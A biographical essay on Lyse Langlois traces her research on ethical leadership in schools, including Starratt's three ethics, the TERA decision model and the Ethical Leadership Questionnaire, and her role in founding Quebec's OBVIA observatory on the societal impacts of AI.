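# Lyse Langlois: from research on ethical leadership to directing Quebec's AI observatory

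## Training and first posts in education, to 2002

Lyse Langlois, born in 1964, is a professor of industrial relations at Université Laval in Quebec City. She is also the founding director of OBVIA, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, a large Quebec research network. Her doctorate is in school administration. Before directing OBVIA, she spent some two decades studying how school principals and other managers make moral decisions.

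Langlois has worked in two academic fields, applied ethics and industrial relations. Applied ethics is the study of what people ought to do in particular practical settings, such as a hospital, a workplace or the use of a new technology. Someone working in it might ask whether an employer may read the staff's email. Industrial relations is the study of work and employment, including the dealings between employers, workers and unions. Langlois came to it fairly late, after several years of research on schools.

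Langlois described her early path in a June 2022 interview with AFDU-Québec, an association of women university graduates. She started in psychology and switched to education after a field placement. For two years she taught French immersion in Ontario, in which children from English-speaking homes do much of their schooling in French. She then earned a master's degree, and two Université Laval professors, Claudine Baudoux and Renée Cloutier, encouraged her to go on to a doctorate. AFDU-Québec gave her a scholarship in 1995.

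### A thesis on the dilemmas of school principals

Langlois's doctorate was in school administration and policy, according to *Vaincre l'exclusion scolaire et sociale des jeunes* (Rousseau and Langlois, 2003), a book on young people whom school has failed. She wrote the thesis at Université Laval and dates it to 1997. Its French title, which begins *Relever les défis de la gestion scolaire*, translates as "Meeting the challenges of school management with a model of ethical leadership: a case study." The thesis remained unpublished, but Langlois summarized the research, which ran from 1995 to 1997, in *Développer une compétence en éthique chez les administrateurs et les administratrices scolaires* (1999).

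Principals told Langlois they felt poorly prepared for schools in which they had to cooperate and share power. Quebec was moving schools in that direction by law, and in 1998 it created governing boards with equal numbers of parents and staff. When a conflict came up, many principals turned at once to statutes, norms and codes of conduct, but Langlois found that few of them reached a full and satisfactory solution that way. Several admitted to applying policies that did not fit the case, and she wrote of a "normative corset" that kept them from acting freely.

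In one of her examples, a secondary school in the Quebec City area hired a young teacher who arrived on the first day wearing a hijab. One manager objected that she was breaking a school rule against head coverings. The administrators consulted the staff, who argued about religion, the equality of the sexes and terrorism, and could not agree. The school then dismissed her on an administrative pretext. In another case, a superior ordered a school manager to add invented names to the list of pupils, because grants depended on enrollment. The manager thought this was dishonest but found it very hard to refuse, fearing for his or her career. Principals also said that they spent most of their time on a few very disruptive pupils, who had to attend school until age 16, and felt uneasy about neglecting everyone else.

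Langlois chose these cases because the usual methods had failed in them. She did not count the disputes that ordinary rules had settled, so the article doesn't show how common such failures were. Still, the cases make it plausible that principals lacked a way to think through problems that the rules didn't resolve. Langlois noted that few universities at the time taught ethics to future teachers or school administrators, and she proposed training based on the perspectives of justice, care and critique.

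### Starratt's three ethics

The three perspectives came from Robert J. Starratt, a professor of educational leadership at Boston College. He had set them out in a 1991 article, "Building an Ethical School," as a theory for people who run schools.

The ethic of justice concerns how people can govern themselves fairly. Langlois (2001), in *Les directions générales et les commissaires scolaires*, distinguished two traditions behind it. In the first, from Thomas Hobbes and John Locke to John Rawls, separate individuals agree to give up some freedom in exchange for the state's protection. In the second, from Aristotle to John Dewey, people learn what is just by taking part in a community. In a school, a rule book that binds everyone alike is close to the first tradition, while a student council is closer to the second.

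The ethic of care concerns what our relationships demand of us. The psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings developed it in the 1980s as part of a feminist criticism of moral theories that considered only rights and rational principles. Starratt described caring as a kind of fidelity, a willingness to accept each person as they are and to do more for them than the law requires.

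Critique means asking who gains from an arrangement and who had the power to set it up. It draws on critical theory, a tradition of social thought whose proponents look for domination in institutions most people take for granted. In an example from Langlois's 1999 article, parents on school committees questioned the value of certain outings, such as yet another visit to a church or the library, and teachers replied that only they were qualified to judge. When Langlois asked who benefited, the parents who chaired the committees said the teachers did, since they could keep the same outings year after year.

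Moral theorists had written much about justice and care but little about critique as a separate ethic, so Langlois drew up a list of its characteristics during her research. By 2001 she had lists for all three ethics. The table gives a selection.

| Ethic | Central question | What a person using it does, in Langlois's lists | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | How can we govern ourselves fairly? | Applies rules impartially, fits the penalty to the fault, hears the person's own version, consults where the law requires it | Duty, responsibility, equality |
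| Care | What do our relationships demand of us? | Listens, protects dignity, avoids wounding people, offers a second chance, checks that people are better after a conflict | Empathy, compassion, kindness, service |
| Critique | Who benefits, and who decided? | Exposes power games and conflicts of interest, names discrimination, explains technical language, reopens an agreement when new arguments appear | Transparency, emancipation, empowerment |

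Besides suspicion of the powerful, Langlois's critique list included the search for consensus through open argument. In this kind of argument, any claim can be challenged, and the best argument is, for the time being, the one that survives every objection. This is close to the thinking of Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher she had mentioned in 1999.

Starratt held that each ethic needs the others to make up for its weaknesses. Critique can show that an arrangement is unjust without showing what should replace it, and someone who only critiques may become a habitual complainer. Justice supplies procedures, but a fair procedure in an unfair system will keep producing unfair results unless somebody questions the system. Without care's regard for the individual, justice can also shrink into rule-keeping. People care most easily about whoever is in front of them, so care needs justice's wider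 view of fairness. In the *Foreword* to Langlois's later book *The Anatomy of Ethical Leadership*, Starratt recalled wanting to combine the three into one interdependent model. Langlois thought this took some courage in 1991, when the defenders of care and of justice were still arguing with each other.

Suppose a principal must decide whether to expel a 15-year-old who has disrupted classes all year and has now hit a classmate. Under the ethic of justice, the principal looks up the rule and checks whether the school has applied it to other pupils for the same offense. The pupil gets to tell his side. The penalty must match the offense, and the rest of the class has a right to learn safely.

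The principal then thinks about the people involved, including whether something is happening to this pupil that nobody at school has asked about, where he will go if he is expelled, and whether any adult there will know him. The classmate who was hit and the teacher, who may be worn out, also need attention. Care might lead the principal to offer a second chance, but only with a plan to keep everyone else safe.

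Critique requires the principal to look beyond this one pupil to the school's expulsion records. If most of the pupils expelled over five years came from one neighborhood, or were newcomers still learning French, the rule may have an effect that its writers never admitted. The principal would also ask who gains from an expulsion. The school gets quieter classrooms, and perhaps avoids paying for a specialist it should have hired long ago.

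A principal who stopped after the first step could follow the procedure perfectly, expel the pupil and miss the pattern in the files. One who relied only on care might, out of sympathy, keep him in school to the detriment of thirty others. One who relied only on critique would have a sound complaint about the school board but would still not have decided what to do on Monday morning. A principal who used all three might settle on a short suspension, regular meetings with a counselor and a review of past expulsions.

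Another principal could go through the same questions and expel him. The framework has no rule for ranking the ethics when they support different decisions, and Langlois argued in 2001 that treating them as opponents went against the idea of the model. It is better understood as a way to keep a decision maker from overlooking something important, and it offers less to a principal who has overlooked nothing and is still torn.

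### Trois-Rivières and the work with Starratt

By 1999 Langlois was at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, a public university between Montreal and Quebec City, and in 2001 she was a professor in its department of education. She also did postdoctoral work with Starratt. In November 2000 they presented a paper, "The Ethical Landscape of Administrative Decisions," at a conference in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

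Starratt had proposed that leaders ought to reason with all three ethics. To find out whether they did, Langlois needed to recognize each ethic in what a manager reported doing. On TERA's *Ethical leadership* page, part of her research program's website, she says she did this in her thesis by identifying the moral actions that belong to each ethic. The same work later contributed to the Ethical Leadership Questionnaire (ELQ).

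Langlois used this method in a study she began in the winter of 2001. She interviewed eleven directors general, the top administrators of Quebec's school boards, and twelve of the elected commissioners who govern those boards. She asked about moral dilemmas they had faced, sent each person the written record of the interview for approval, and sorted the actions they described under the three ethics. She then checked her sorting with ALCESTE, a program that groups passages of text by their vocabulary.

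Her participants drew on one or two of the ethics, and none used all three on the same problem. Male directors with ten years' experience or less relied on rules and procedures, which they believed guaranteed equal treatment. Female directors used the rules as reference points but complained that the rules left some inequities untouched. They regularly met the people a decision would affect and explained it to them. Men with more than fifteen years in the job did much the same. Among the commissioners, critique was the most visible ethic, though newly elected commissioners were more concerned with pupils' well-being.

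Langlois found the worst friction among the commissioners themselves, not between administrators and politicians as she had expected. The commissioners had split into factions, and the merger of school boards in the late 1990s had made the divisions more obvious. She called the results preliminary. She divided 23 people by sex, role and experience, so some groups can only have held a handful, and the contrast between men and women is at most something for a larger study to test. It is harder to explain by the way she divided the groups why nobody used all three ethics. That result suggests that managers would have to learn to meet Starratt's ideal.

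### The CFER chair

Langlois's other work at Trois-Rivières was on a new kind of school, the *centre de formation en entreprise et récupération* (CFER), roughly a "business and recycling training center." On the *Research* page of her website, Langlois states that she founded the university's CFER research chair and was its first holder, from 2001 to 2002. Audet and Julien (2006), in *L'entrepreneuriat social au Québec*, describe the centers as schools for dropouts aged 16 to 18 who learn partly by working in a business. By then about twenty regions of Quebec had one.

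Five teachers in Victoriaville opened the first CFER in September 1990. They had watched pupils with serious learning difficulties fail year after year, and concluded that the school would have to change to suit the pupils. They dropped the usual timetable of separate subjects. Each pupil received a daily newspaper, which the class read and discussed at the start of the morning. Small teams of pupils presented traveling exhibits on recycling, water and energy at other schools, often to audiences with more schooling than they had. The centers also ran about thirty businesses, most based on waste materials, and the education ministry recognized the training with a certificate. In her chapter of the 2003 book, Langlois credited the new school with halving the Victoriaville school board's dropout rate, but she gave no figures.

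Langlois cited studies from the 1990s that found 36 percent of young Quebecers left school without a secondary diploma. Unemployment was 38.4 percent among people aged 15 to 29 with only eight years of schooling. Yet nobody had done empirical research on the CFERs. In 2000 and 2001 she did an exploratory study of one center, as a first step toward covering all of them. She wanted to understand how it worked, who led it and what drew young people to it.

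She recorded interviews with people at the center, using a questionnaire on organizational culture that other researchers had tested in Quebec schools. The questionnaire sorts what people describe into three layers. The surface layer is visible habits, such as the use of rooms, daily rituals and ways of talking. The second is the values that members hold, and the deepest is the assumptions they rarely discuss.

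While she was collecting her data, the center fell into a crisis. The teachers and the managers of its business side came into open conflict, and production began to crowd out the pupils' education. Langlois had set out to describe the center's educational leadership, meaning leadership that reconciles teaching with administration, but she concluded that it had none. This lack unsettled teachers and pupils, and within months it had undone much of what the staff had built over four years. Langlois described the change with a French pun, saying that the center went from a *milieu de vie* (a place to live) to a *milieu de survie* (a place to survive).

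This was one center in an exceptionally bad year, and other contributors to the book were more favorable. Nadia Rousseau, its co-editor, studied pupils' experience at a CFER and judged it positive and enriching. The sociologist Antoine Baby wrote that most Quebec programs for struggling pupils produced obedient employees, and praised the CFERs as an exception. But Rousseau and Baby both held positions with the chair, which also helped pay for the book. This makes Langlois's chapter more interesting, because in it the chair's own founder reported that a CFER could lose its purpose within months.

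When the book appeared in 2003, Rousseau held the chair. Langlois had moved to the department of industrial relations at Université Laval.

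## Research on ethical leadership at Université Laval, from 2002

After moving to industrial relations, Langlois kept asking managers about their moral dilemmas. Lapointe, Langlois and colleagues (2016), in *An International Cross-Cultural Validation of the Ethical Leadership Questionnaire (ELQ)*, counted more than 200 interviews with Canadian school leaders between 1994 and 2000. By 2016, there had been another 200 in hospitals, police forces, engineering firms, international companies and public services in Canada and France. Langlois used these interviews to develop TERA, a method for making ethical decisions. She and her colleagues also built the ELQ, a questionnaire on how often managers act on care, justice and critique.

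### The case against managing by targets and rules

Langlois began a book on this research in 2005 and finished it in the fall of 2007. It came out in French in 2008 and in English as *The Anatomy of Ethical Leadership* (Langlois, 2011), under a license that lets anyone copy it for noncommercial use.

The book opens with a criticism of "instrumental rationality," the habit of seeking the most efficient way to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is good. In Langlois's account, twentieth-century managers acquired more and more tools for controlling staff and raising output, and came to treat employees as another resource. Schools and universities followed when they began to treat students as clients. She thought that people managed this way tend to do only what their contract requires and lose the habit of judging for themselves.

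She also objected to excessive reliance on law and procedure. She accepted that organizations need rules, but several managers had told her that rules could protect the wrong person. An employee who harasses colleagues may go on working beside them for a long time, because a manager without written evidence must first build a file.

Langlois took much of this criticism from French sociologists such as Vincent de Gaulejac and Pierre Bourdieu, and she had little data of her own on the effects of the profit motive. She had better evidence on hierarchy. At a large private engineering company, she found that engineers usually had wide freedom to decide, but had to send their decisions on difficult problems to their superiors for approval.

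In another project, conducted across Canada, about forty administrators told her they had no ethical dilemmas at work. Their organization required them to justify every decision by existing rules and get a superior's approval. Some were uneasy about this but also said it relieved them of responsibility. Langlois concluded that the organization had kept them from developing ethical sensitivity, the ability to notice and consciously question the ethical risks in a situation. Some administrators may have preferred not to discuss their dilemmas with her. But the remark about responsibility supports her conclusion, since people with no hard choices would have had little responsibility to be relieved of.

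### The TERA model

Langlois designed the TERA model for people who miss ethical problems and for those who see them but don't act. The initials come from the French for "ethical, responsible and authentic trajectory." She called the model's three steps knowledge, volition and action.

In the first step, the decision maker studies the situation under each of Starratt's ethics in turn, using a list of questions Langlois wrote. For critique, they identify who benefits and who stands to lose. For care, they check whether they have listened to everyone involved and understood each person's view. For justice, they gather the facts, read the relevant laws and policies, and find out whether they have the authority to act. Under each ethic, they also write down the likely consequences and the value at stake. Langlois found that most people favor one ethic, and that some add a second or third with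 experience.

Volition means choosing a value and finding the will to defend it. The person decides which ethic will take priority, considers what this choice may neglect, and prepares arguments that could stand up to questions from colleagues or the public. At this stage, some participants in Langlois's training sessions discovered that they had no firm convictions and were too confused to continue.

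The last step is to make the decision and carry it out. Before announcing it, the decision maker imagines having to defend it in the media and asks whether it sets a precedent and whether it will still seem fair later.

Langlois added a sequence of steps to Starratt's account of what a leader should consider, including a step for volition, or the will. She put volition in the middle because her research had led her to see it as the foundation of the process. She also found that the tension lay mainly between volition and action. People could see quite clearly what they ought to do and still not do it. They told her that they lacked motivation, or that their workplace had deteriorated so far that speaking up would endanger their career and their health. A controlling superior could also stop them. In his foreword, Starratt credited her with creating a learning process through which leaders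 came to use the three ethics deliberately.

### Nadine's dilemma

Langlois illustrated the steps with an invented case. Nadine, a human resources advisor at a school board, notices that the board has given a part-time teaching position to Teacher A, although Teacher B has more experience and should have had it. Teacher B stands to lose several thousand dollars and some seniority. The job starts in early July, when many people are on vacation, and Teacher B has a limited time to file a complaint.

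Nadine tells her supervisor and suggests giving Teacher B the job. The supervisor decides to say nothing and let the time run out. At first Nadine goes along with this out of loyalty. Then she looks more closely at the file and finds that this seems to be an established practice, and that her supervisor is very friendly with Teacher A.

In the knowledge step, Nadine applies the ethic of justice by considering the collective agreement, the rules for posting jobs, the grievance deadline and her own professional code, which requires integrity. She sees that the board could lose money and damage its reputation. Under the ethic of care, she considers Teacher B, who may leave for another employer, and others who could suffer the same treatment. Under the ethic of critique, she recognizes that one person is benefiting at another's expense because the board is withholding the information.

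Nadine now has to decide whether she is willing to act. She could keep quiet to protect her place on the team, or insist on a correction and perhaps lose her supervisor's goodwill. Langlois has her conclude that silence would make her party to an irresponsible practice, which she can't accept. She gives priority to critique and would defend the value of equity.

The book leaves open what Nadine does next. She might write to her supervisor's superior, or tell Teacher B about the mistake before the deadline. The media test would help her, because it is hard to imagine the supervisor defending the silence in a newspaper.

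All three ethics support Teacher B, so Nadine never has to choose between them. Her difficulty is that she could lose something by doing the right thing. The case therefore shows well why Langlois added volition to Starratt's model. But TERA has no rule for ranking the ethics when they conflict, and Langlois wrote that it was not a recipe.

Langlois tried out the model in workplaces with help from staff at the Ontario College of Teachers and a Quebec school board. Plante's (2008) master's thesis at Université Laval, *Analyse du dispositif de formation TERA visant le développement de la compétence*, examined the training course for school managers, meant to make them aware of an ethical approach to decisions. Langlois and Claire Lapointe, an education professor at the university, also followed participants in a three-year project. They used an early version of the ELQ before and after the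 training and found that filling it in helped participants understand the three ethics and take charge of their own development.

### The Ethical Leadership Questionnaire

Langlois had criticized the usual research on ethical decisions, in which students read a short invented story and say what they would do. Because the dilemma is already laid out in the story, the researcher can't find out whether the students would have noticed it. Students also lack an administrator's experience. She preferred to ask managers about dilemmas they had faced, and used their answers to write the questions for the ELQ.

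The current version has 23 statements. Respondents rate how often each one is true of them, from 1 for "never" to 6 for "always." Ten statements measure the ethic of care, seven critique and six justice, and the score for each ethic is the average of its ratings. A principal who answers mostly 5 on the care statements and mostly 2 on the critique statements would appear to listen to people but seldom ask who benefits from the way things are.

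| Ethic | Statements | Examples, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 10 | I listen to the people involved; I protect each person's dignity; I expect people to make mistakes |
| Critique | 7 | I speak out against unfair practices; I worry when some groups have advantages over others |
| Justice | 6 | I follow rules and procedures; I check which laws apply; I fit the penalty to the mistake |

In *Development and validity of the Ethical Leadership Questionnaire* (2014), Langlois, Lapointe and colleagues reported two studies, with 200 and 668 respondents. The larger group consisted of educational leaders in Quebec and Ontario, almost equally divided between men and women. The researchers split it at random into four groups of 167 and used one for each stage of the analysis.

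They first used item response theory to measure how well each question separated people with a lot of some trait from people with little. In the second group, they checked whether the answers formed three clusters matching care, justice and critique. One test allowed each question to belong to only one ethic, and a more flexible test allowed it to be related to all three. In the third group, they checked whether men and women with the same underlying tendencies gave the same answers. If they don't, a gap between their average scores may come only from the wording. In the last group, the researchers estimated how each ethic was related to ethical sensitivity.

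The three-part structure held, and it was the same for men and women. The researchers also dropped questions tied much more closely to another ethic than to the intended one, which left 23 questions. Removing such questions makes the clusters neater in the sample used, so a new sample is needed to confirm them. Langlois and her co-authors called for more replications.

They described the result as validating Starratt's model, and it does in the limited sense that school leaders' answers can be sorted into his three ethics. But Starratt's main claim was that leaders ought to combine all three. A survey of habits can't establish that, or show that leaders who combine them make better decisions.

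Critique was significantly related to ethical sensitivity. Langlois had reported in her book that it was the only one of the three ethics that predicted sensitivity, and the 2014 article advised schools that want more ethical leaders to pay particular attention to it. The advice is plausible, since somebody who regularly asks who benefits will probably notice more problems. But noticing more problems could also make people more critical. The two ideas also overlap, because the critique score includes concern about other people's unfair advantages, and people have to notice those advantages to be concerned about them.

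### Testing the questionnaire in other countries

Researchers in Israel, Malta, Sweden and Turkey then gave the ELQ to school leaders, and Lapointe and colleagues compared each country with Canada. Their table of participants lists 1,632 people, though the totals vary slightly within the article. The Canadian group was apparently the same sample as in 2014, since the numbers of men and women match.

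The researchers wanted to know whether a question meant the same thing in every country. For example, a Swedish and a Canadian principal might be equally committed to justice, but the Swede might rate one statement lower because it sounds harsher in Swedish. Anyone comparing the two countries' scores would mistake this difference in language for a difference in ethics.

| Country | Participants | Who they were | Questions that worked differently than in Canada |
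|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 117 | Mostly principals and vice-principals from Arab schools who were taking a master's degree | 3 |
| Malta | 130 | Volunteers from all school sectors | 5 |
| Sweden | 257 | Principals in a national training program | 7 |
| Turkey | 460 | Volunteers among 3,860 administrators in one province | 4 |

Ten of the 23 questions worked differently in at least one country. The researchers checked the translations and found one change of meaning, in Swedish, where a statement about situations that favor certain groups had become one about some children getting more privileges than others. The co-authors then wrote down what each of the ten questions meant to principals in their own country and compared their answers. They decided to reword only one. "I conduct an investigation" had been understood in different ways in Israel and Sweden, so it became an inquiry into the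 situation. They concluded that the ELQ was otherwise valid across cultures.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The statistical differences on the other nine questions remained, and the researchers set them aside based on their own short definitions. Some of those definitions do not match very well. For the statement about favored groups, the Canadian definition concerned making people aware of unequal advantages, while the Maltese one concerned giving support where it is needed, with the consent of management and staff. The statistical method also assumed that the questions cluster in the same way in both countries, so it could not test whether they do. Lapointe and colleagues acknowledged that their samples did not represent each country's school leaders, and wanted to discuss the findings with principals there. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to rank countries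 by their ELQ scores.

A more basic limit, which applies in Canada too, is that respondents rate themselves. Their answers show what managers believe about their own conduct, or are willing to say about it. This is useful in training, where a low score on critique may surprise a manager. But people like to think well of themselves, and managers who say they "always" listen may have staff who disagree. Employees could rate their managers instead, though they don't see everything a manager does. High scores on all three ethics also don't show that a manager has ever used them together on one problem, as Starratt recommended. Langlois had found nobody who did this in her interviews with directors general and commissioners in 2001.

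Gary Yukl of the University at Albany and three colleagues developed a different questionnaire on ethical leadership, according to the abstract of their article published by Social Science Space (2012). They compared its scores with the quality of relations between leaders and staff and with the performance of work units. The ELQ studies of 2014 and 2016 had no such outside measure, so they do not show whether schools are better off when their principals score high.

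### Ethical sensitivity and ethical culture

The forty administrators who reported no dilemmas had already led Langlois to think that a workplace could dull its members' ethical sensitivity. She later developed two more questionnaires, one on ethical sensitivity and one on ethical culture, meaning the habits and rules that help or hinder an organization's members in raising and resolving ethical questions. Université Laval's *Promoting an ethical culture* lists the reasons she found why people don't act on ethical concerns. Some had trouble recognizing an ethical issue, some lacked the ability to deal with it, some worked in an organization that discouraged such questions, and some feared reprisals. She also met people who suffered because their employers asked them to act against their professional values.

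Training can help with the first two problems, but it can do little for an employee who sees the issue clearly, knows what to do and expects to be punished for doing it. In that case the organization has to change, so Langlois's interest in culture was a necessary addition to TERA.

She distinguished four types of ethical culture: empowering, supportive, controlling and indifferent. Judging by the names, the first two encourage people to act and the last two hold them back. Suppose a nurse believes her hospital sends elderly patients home too early to free up beds. In a supportive culture, her manager would take the concern seriously. In an empowering one, she might also be able to delay a discharge while the team discussed it. In a controlling culture, her manager would tell her to follow the discharge policy. In an indifferent one, she could raise the concern, but nothing would happen.

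Université Laval says the surveys showed that culture strongly influences sensitivity and leadership, but it gives no figures. If the same employees rated themselves and their workplace, their general mood about the job may explain some of the connection. Langlois compares levels of ethical culture to thermometer readings in *Ethical culture*, a Université Laval page that links to a 2025 document on the subject.

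Langlois also knew from experience how hard it is to change a culture. She helped hospitals, school boards, colleges and municipal bodies in Quebec City write statements of their values. In her book she recommended open discussions of at least two hours in which rank did not count, and working groups with members from across the staff. She noticed that employers often used codes of conduct to discipline ordinary employees more than managers. Managers who tried to start discussing ethics soon met opposition, sometimes from people who feared it would expose their own behavior. Some opponents asked the union to step in.

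### Teaching and the Willower award

Langlois also worked on ways to teach ethical decision making at the university. She and Michael Power, a colleague at Université Laval, described one such project in *Designing a Simulator for Teaching Ethical Decision-making* (Power and Langlois, 2010), published in a collection on educational games and simulations. In her book, Langlois had called simulations a good way to start an intense discussion and get a first impression of someone's moral sensitivity, though she did not think researchers could generalize from them.

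In December 2018, Université Laval (2018) announced that Langlois and Lapointe had received the Willower Award of Excellence from the Consortium for the Study of Leadership and Ethics in Education. The consortium honored their research for improving the theoretical and practical understanding of ethical reasoning and decision making in education. The prize came from specialists in Langlois's field, some of whom probably knew her well. She had spent a research year at Pennsylvania State University with Paul Begley, who also studied ethics in school leadership, and an author biography at 49th Shelf's *Lyse Langlois* lists her as a trustee of that university's Center for the Study of Leadership and Ethics. By 2018 she had worked in industrial relations for some fifteen years, but the award was for her research on schools.

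## University posts, IDÉA and the founding of OBVIA, 2006 to 2019

While studying how managers make decisions, Langlois took on management posts herself at Université Laval. She ran her department's graduate studies and then the department, and later helped lead the Faculty of Social Sciences. She also directed IDÉA, the university's Institute of Applied Ethics. In December 2018, Quebec's public research funds financed the observatory that became OBVIA, with Langlois in charge.

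### Administrative posts

Langlois's website gives dates for all her university posts. Some of these dates conflict with her profiles at Laval's Intelligence and Data Institute and at Future Earth, an international network for sustainability research. Her 2022 interview with AFDU-Québec also differs from the website.

| Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Director of graduate studies, Department of Industrial Relations | 2006 to 2011 | Langlois |
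| Head of the Department of Industrial Relations | 2014 to 2015 | Langlois |
| Vice-dean of research, Faculty of Social Sciences | 2015 to 2019 | Langlois |
| | 2016 to 2019 | Future Earth; the 2022 interview also has 2016 as the start |
| Director of IDÉA | 2015 to 2022 | Langlois |
| | From 2016 | Intelligence and Data Institute; 2022 interview |

The two starting dates for the vice-dean post may reflect a gap between Langlois's selection and her first day. Dean François Gélineau wrote in his *Plan d'action pour la Faculté des sciences sociales, 2019-2023* (Gélineau, 2019) that he took office at the end of November 2015. If he chose Langlois that December, she could have started in January 2016. There may have been a similar gap at IDÉA, but nothing confirms it.

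The Intelligence and Data Institute's profile still lists Langlois as director of IDÉA. Her own site is more believable because it gives an end date for that role, and university profiles often go years without an update.

According to the same profile, she has been a full professor since 2002, which is almost certainly wrong. Her 2011 book calls her an associate professor, as does the author note at 49th Shelf. Future Earth lists her as a "professor" since 2002, without a rank, so 2002 is probably the year she joined the department. Her website calls her a full professor in its entry on Laval's 2014–2015 teaching awards, where she won a prize for a digital simulator called "Ethical analysis: the OPTIMEX case." She therefore seems to have been promoted between 2011 and 2015, unless she wrote the entry later and used her newer title.

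Langlois joined the ethics committee of a Quebec City school district in 2009. From 2016 she sat on the boards of the professors' pension plan and of Maison Michel-Sarrazin, which provides palliative care.

### The Institute of Applied Ethics

IDÉA was more than a decade old when Langlois took it over. Larose reported in *L'Institut d'éthique appliquée verra le jour* that Laval's university council backed the project by 52 votes to none on April 6, 2004. The university already had about fifty undergraduate and thirty graduate courses dealing with ethics. The faculties of theology, philosophy, law and medicine supported the institute at the time.

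Langlois's faculty, social sciences, had joined the institute by the time the rector opened it in November. According to Université Laval's *Inauguration de l'Institut d'éthique appliquée*, the institute started with about twenty professors. Langlois was a researcher there from the beginning. Luc Bégin, one of the founders, works on moral and legal philosophy and became president of Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology in 2024, as reported in Université Laval's *Luc Bégin nommé président de la Commission de l'éthique en science* (2024).

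The institute had two branches. The first covered science and biotechnology, including medicine, food and the environment. Langlois's research on managers belonged to the second, which covered public and organizational ethics, including government, business, the professions and education. The founders didn't list AI or digital technology among the institute's subjects.

The founders of the Institut d'éthique appliquée (IDÉA) wanted its members to take part in public debates, for example on genetics or on how to share out scarce health resources. In the institute's *L'éthique appliquée, en théorie et en pratique* (2013), one of the founders argued for both studying and practicing applied ethics because each helps the other. IDÉA also had an ethics clinic for organizations, which suited Langlois because she had already been advising organizations on their values.

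As director, she continued this mix of research and practical help. In May 2017, IDÉA and the university's research office held a three-day event on research integrity for professors, students, administrators and research staff (Université Laval, *Pour une conduite responsable qui s'outille*, 2017). In October 2018, the institute produced a white paper on ethical competence in health, *Observatoire : chantier compétence éthique et santé* (Frikha, 2018).

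Langlois also helped create a regional center for health ethics. Hospitals and social services around Quebec City had their own ethics staff, who advised on difficult cases but had few resources for sharing their experience. The center brought together ten health institutions, three universities and IDÉA, in a territory of 1.8 million people. In *Pôle régional en éthique clinique, professionnelle et organisationnelle*, the university's health network, RUISSSUL, credited the project to the efforts of Langlois and two colleagues and to money from Laval's research office and its dean of medicine. Langlois would do much the same work on a larger scale at OBVIA, connecting researchers from many institutions with public bodies that had practical problems.

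### From a forum to a call for proposals

The idea for the observatory came from the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's public research funding bodies, headed by Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, who also advises the government. In *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique*, slides for a talk in Belgium, Quirion (2018) described a boom in Montreal. Google and Facebook had opened AI laboratories there, and Quebec had set aside 100 million Canadian dollars over five years for an AI industry cluster. He also warned of risks to jobs, privacy and democracy, and one of his examples was Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that used the Facebook data of tens of millions of people for political advertising.

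The first step was a forum on socially responsible AI in Montreal on November 2 and 3, 2017. More than 400 people attended, according to the annual report of the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2018). The FRQ then proposed an observatory that would bring together the province's researchers on the subject.

On March 27, 2018, the FRQ and Université de Montréal held a workshop on the planned observatory. Nearly a hundred people came, from all of Quebec's universities as well as from government departments, civil society and the AI sector. They discussed what the observatory should do, how to govern it and who should fund it, as reported in the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018).

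Quirion and the FRQ opened the call for proposals on May 4, in partnership with the economy ministry. They wanted an organization that would do research, follow new developments, train people, inform public policy and keep up a dialogue with citizens.

### The bid and the award

In the 2022 interview, Langlois said that she wrote the bid with a team. Other accounts identify only a few people who may have shaped it. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, a professor at Polytechnique Montréal and head of the Montreal research center CIRANO, was "very involved throughout the process," according to CIRANO (2018), which could refer to the bid or to the wider discussions before it. François Laviolette, a computer scientist who directed Laval's big data research center, spoke for the winning side in Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). He welcomed the funders' choice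 of Laval and said that people there had been thinking about AI for some time.

No rival bid appears in the accounts from 2018. Laval may have beaten other universities, but it quite plausibly led the only serious proposal, since the FRQ wanted to unite Quebec's researchers and the obvious competitors, including Université de Montréal and McGill, were partners in Laval's project.

The FRQ announced the award on December 3, 2018, at a forum in Montreal. The observatory would get 7.5 million Canadian dollars over five years and bring together nearly 160 researchers, with Langlois as scientific director, according to Université Laval's *International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies* (2018). The observatory's first acronym, OIISIAN, came from its French name.

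The grant was 1.5 million dollars a year, or a little over 9,000 dollars per researcher. That could pay for a small staff, events and modest projects, but most members would need other funding for their research. Quebec's commitment to the AI industry cluster was about thirteen times as large.

Laval was to host the observatory for five years. A university in another region would follow, and then an institution in Montreal, according to University Affairs' *Ensuring a responsible and ethical development of artificial intelligence*. Its members came from nine universities and nine CEGEPs, Quebec's public colleges.

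Langlois's launch slides for OISIAN, *Observatoire sur les impacts sociaux de l'IA et du numérique*, set out four functions: research, monitoring, public deliberation and public policy. The research covered eight themes, including health, work, education, law and culture. Sample questions included how to measure data centers' effect on the climate and how to make sure that public bodies use AI responsibly.

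The slides also list Google, IBM and Ubisoft among the members and partners, along with a public service union and Quebec's privacy regulator. McGill University's *McGill participates in newly-launched coalition for responsible AI* lists ten participants, two of whom led the Montreal laboratories of Facebook and DeepMind while teaching at the university. Such people know how companies build AI, which is useful to an observatory. They also have an interest in what it concludes about their employers, so it would need firm rules to protect its independence.

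Langlois said in the 2022 interview that work began in January 2019, but according to the slides, it began that summer. Both dates could be right if she spent the first months hiring staff and organizing the network. The observatory had its present name by the time of its first call for projects, *Appel à projets innovants (2019-2022)* (OBVIA, 2019).

### What prepared Langlois for the job

Langlois had far more experience in ethics and research administration than in AI. As vice-dean and director of IDÉA, she had worked with researchers from many disciplines, and she had studied managers in hospitals, schools and companies. When the FRQ announced the award, she said that past technologies had transformed jobs and created new ones. AI may not follow that pattern. She also said that the observatory should work with unions as well as industry, and her background in industrial relations made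 her well placed to bring both into the discussion.

Langlois worked most closely with data in PULSAR, a Laval project to build a shared platform for health research. She sat on its scientific steering committee from 2016 to 2019. Dozens of researchers from several faculties discussed what could go wrong with people's health data and how to protect the public. Langlois wanted to add an ethics audit to check regularly whether the safeguards were working.

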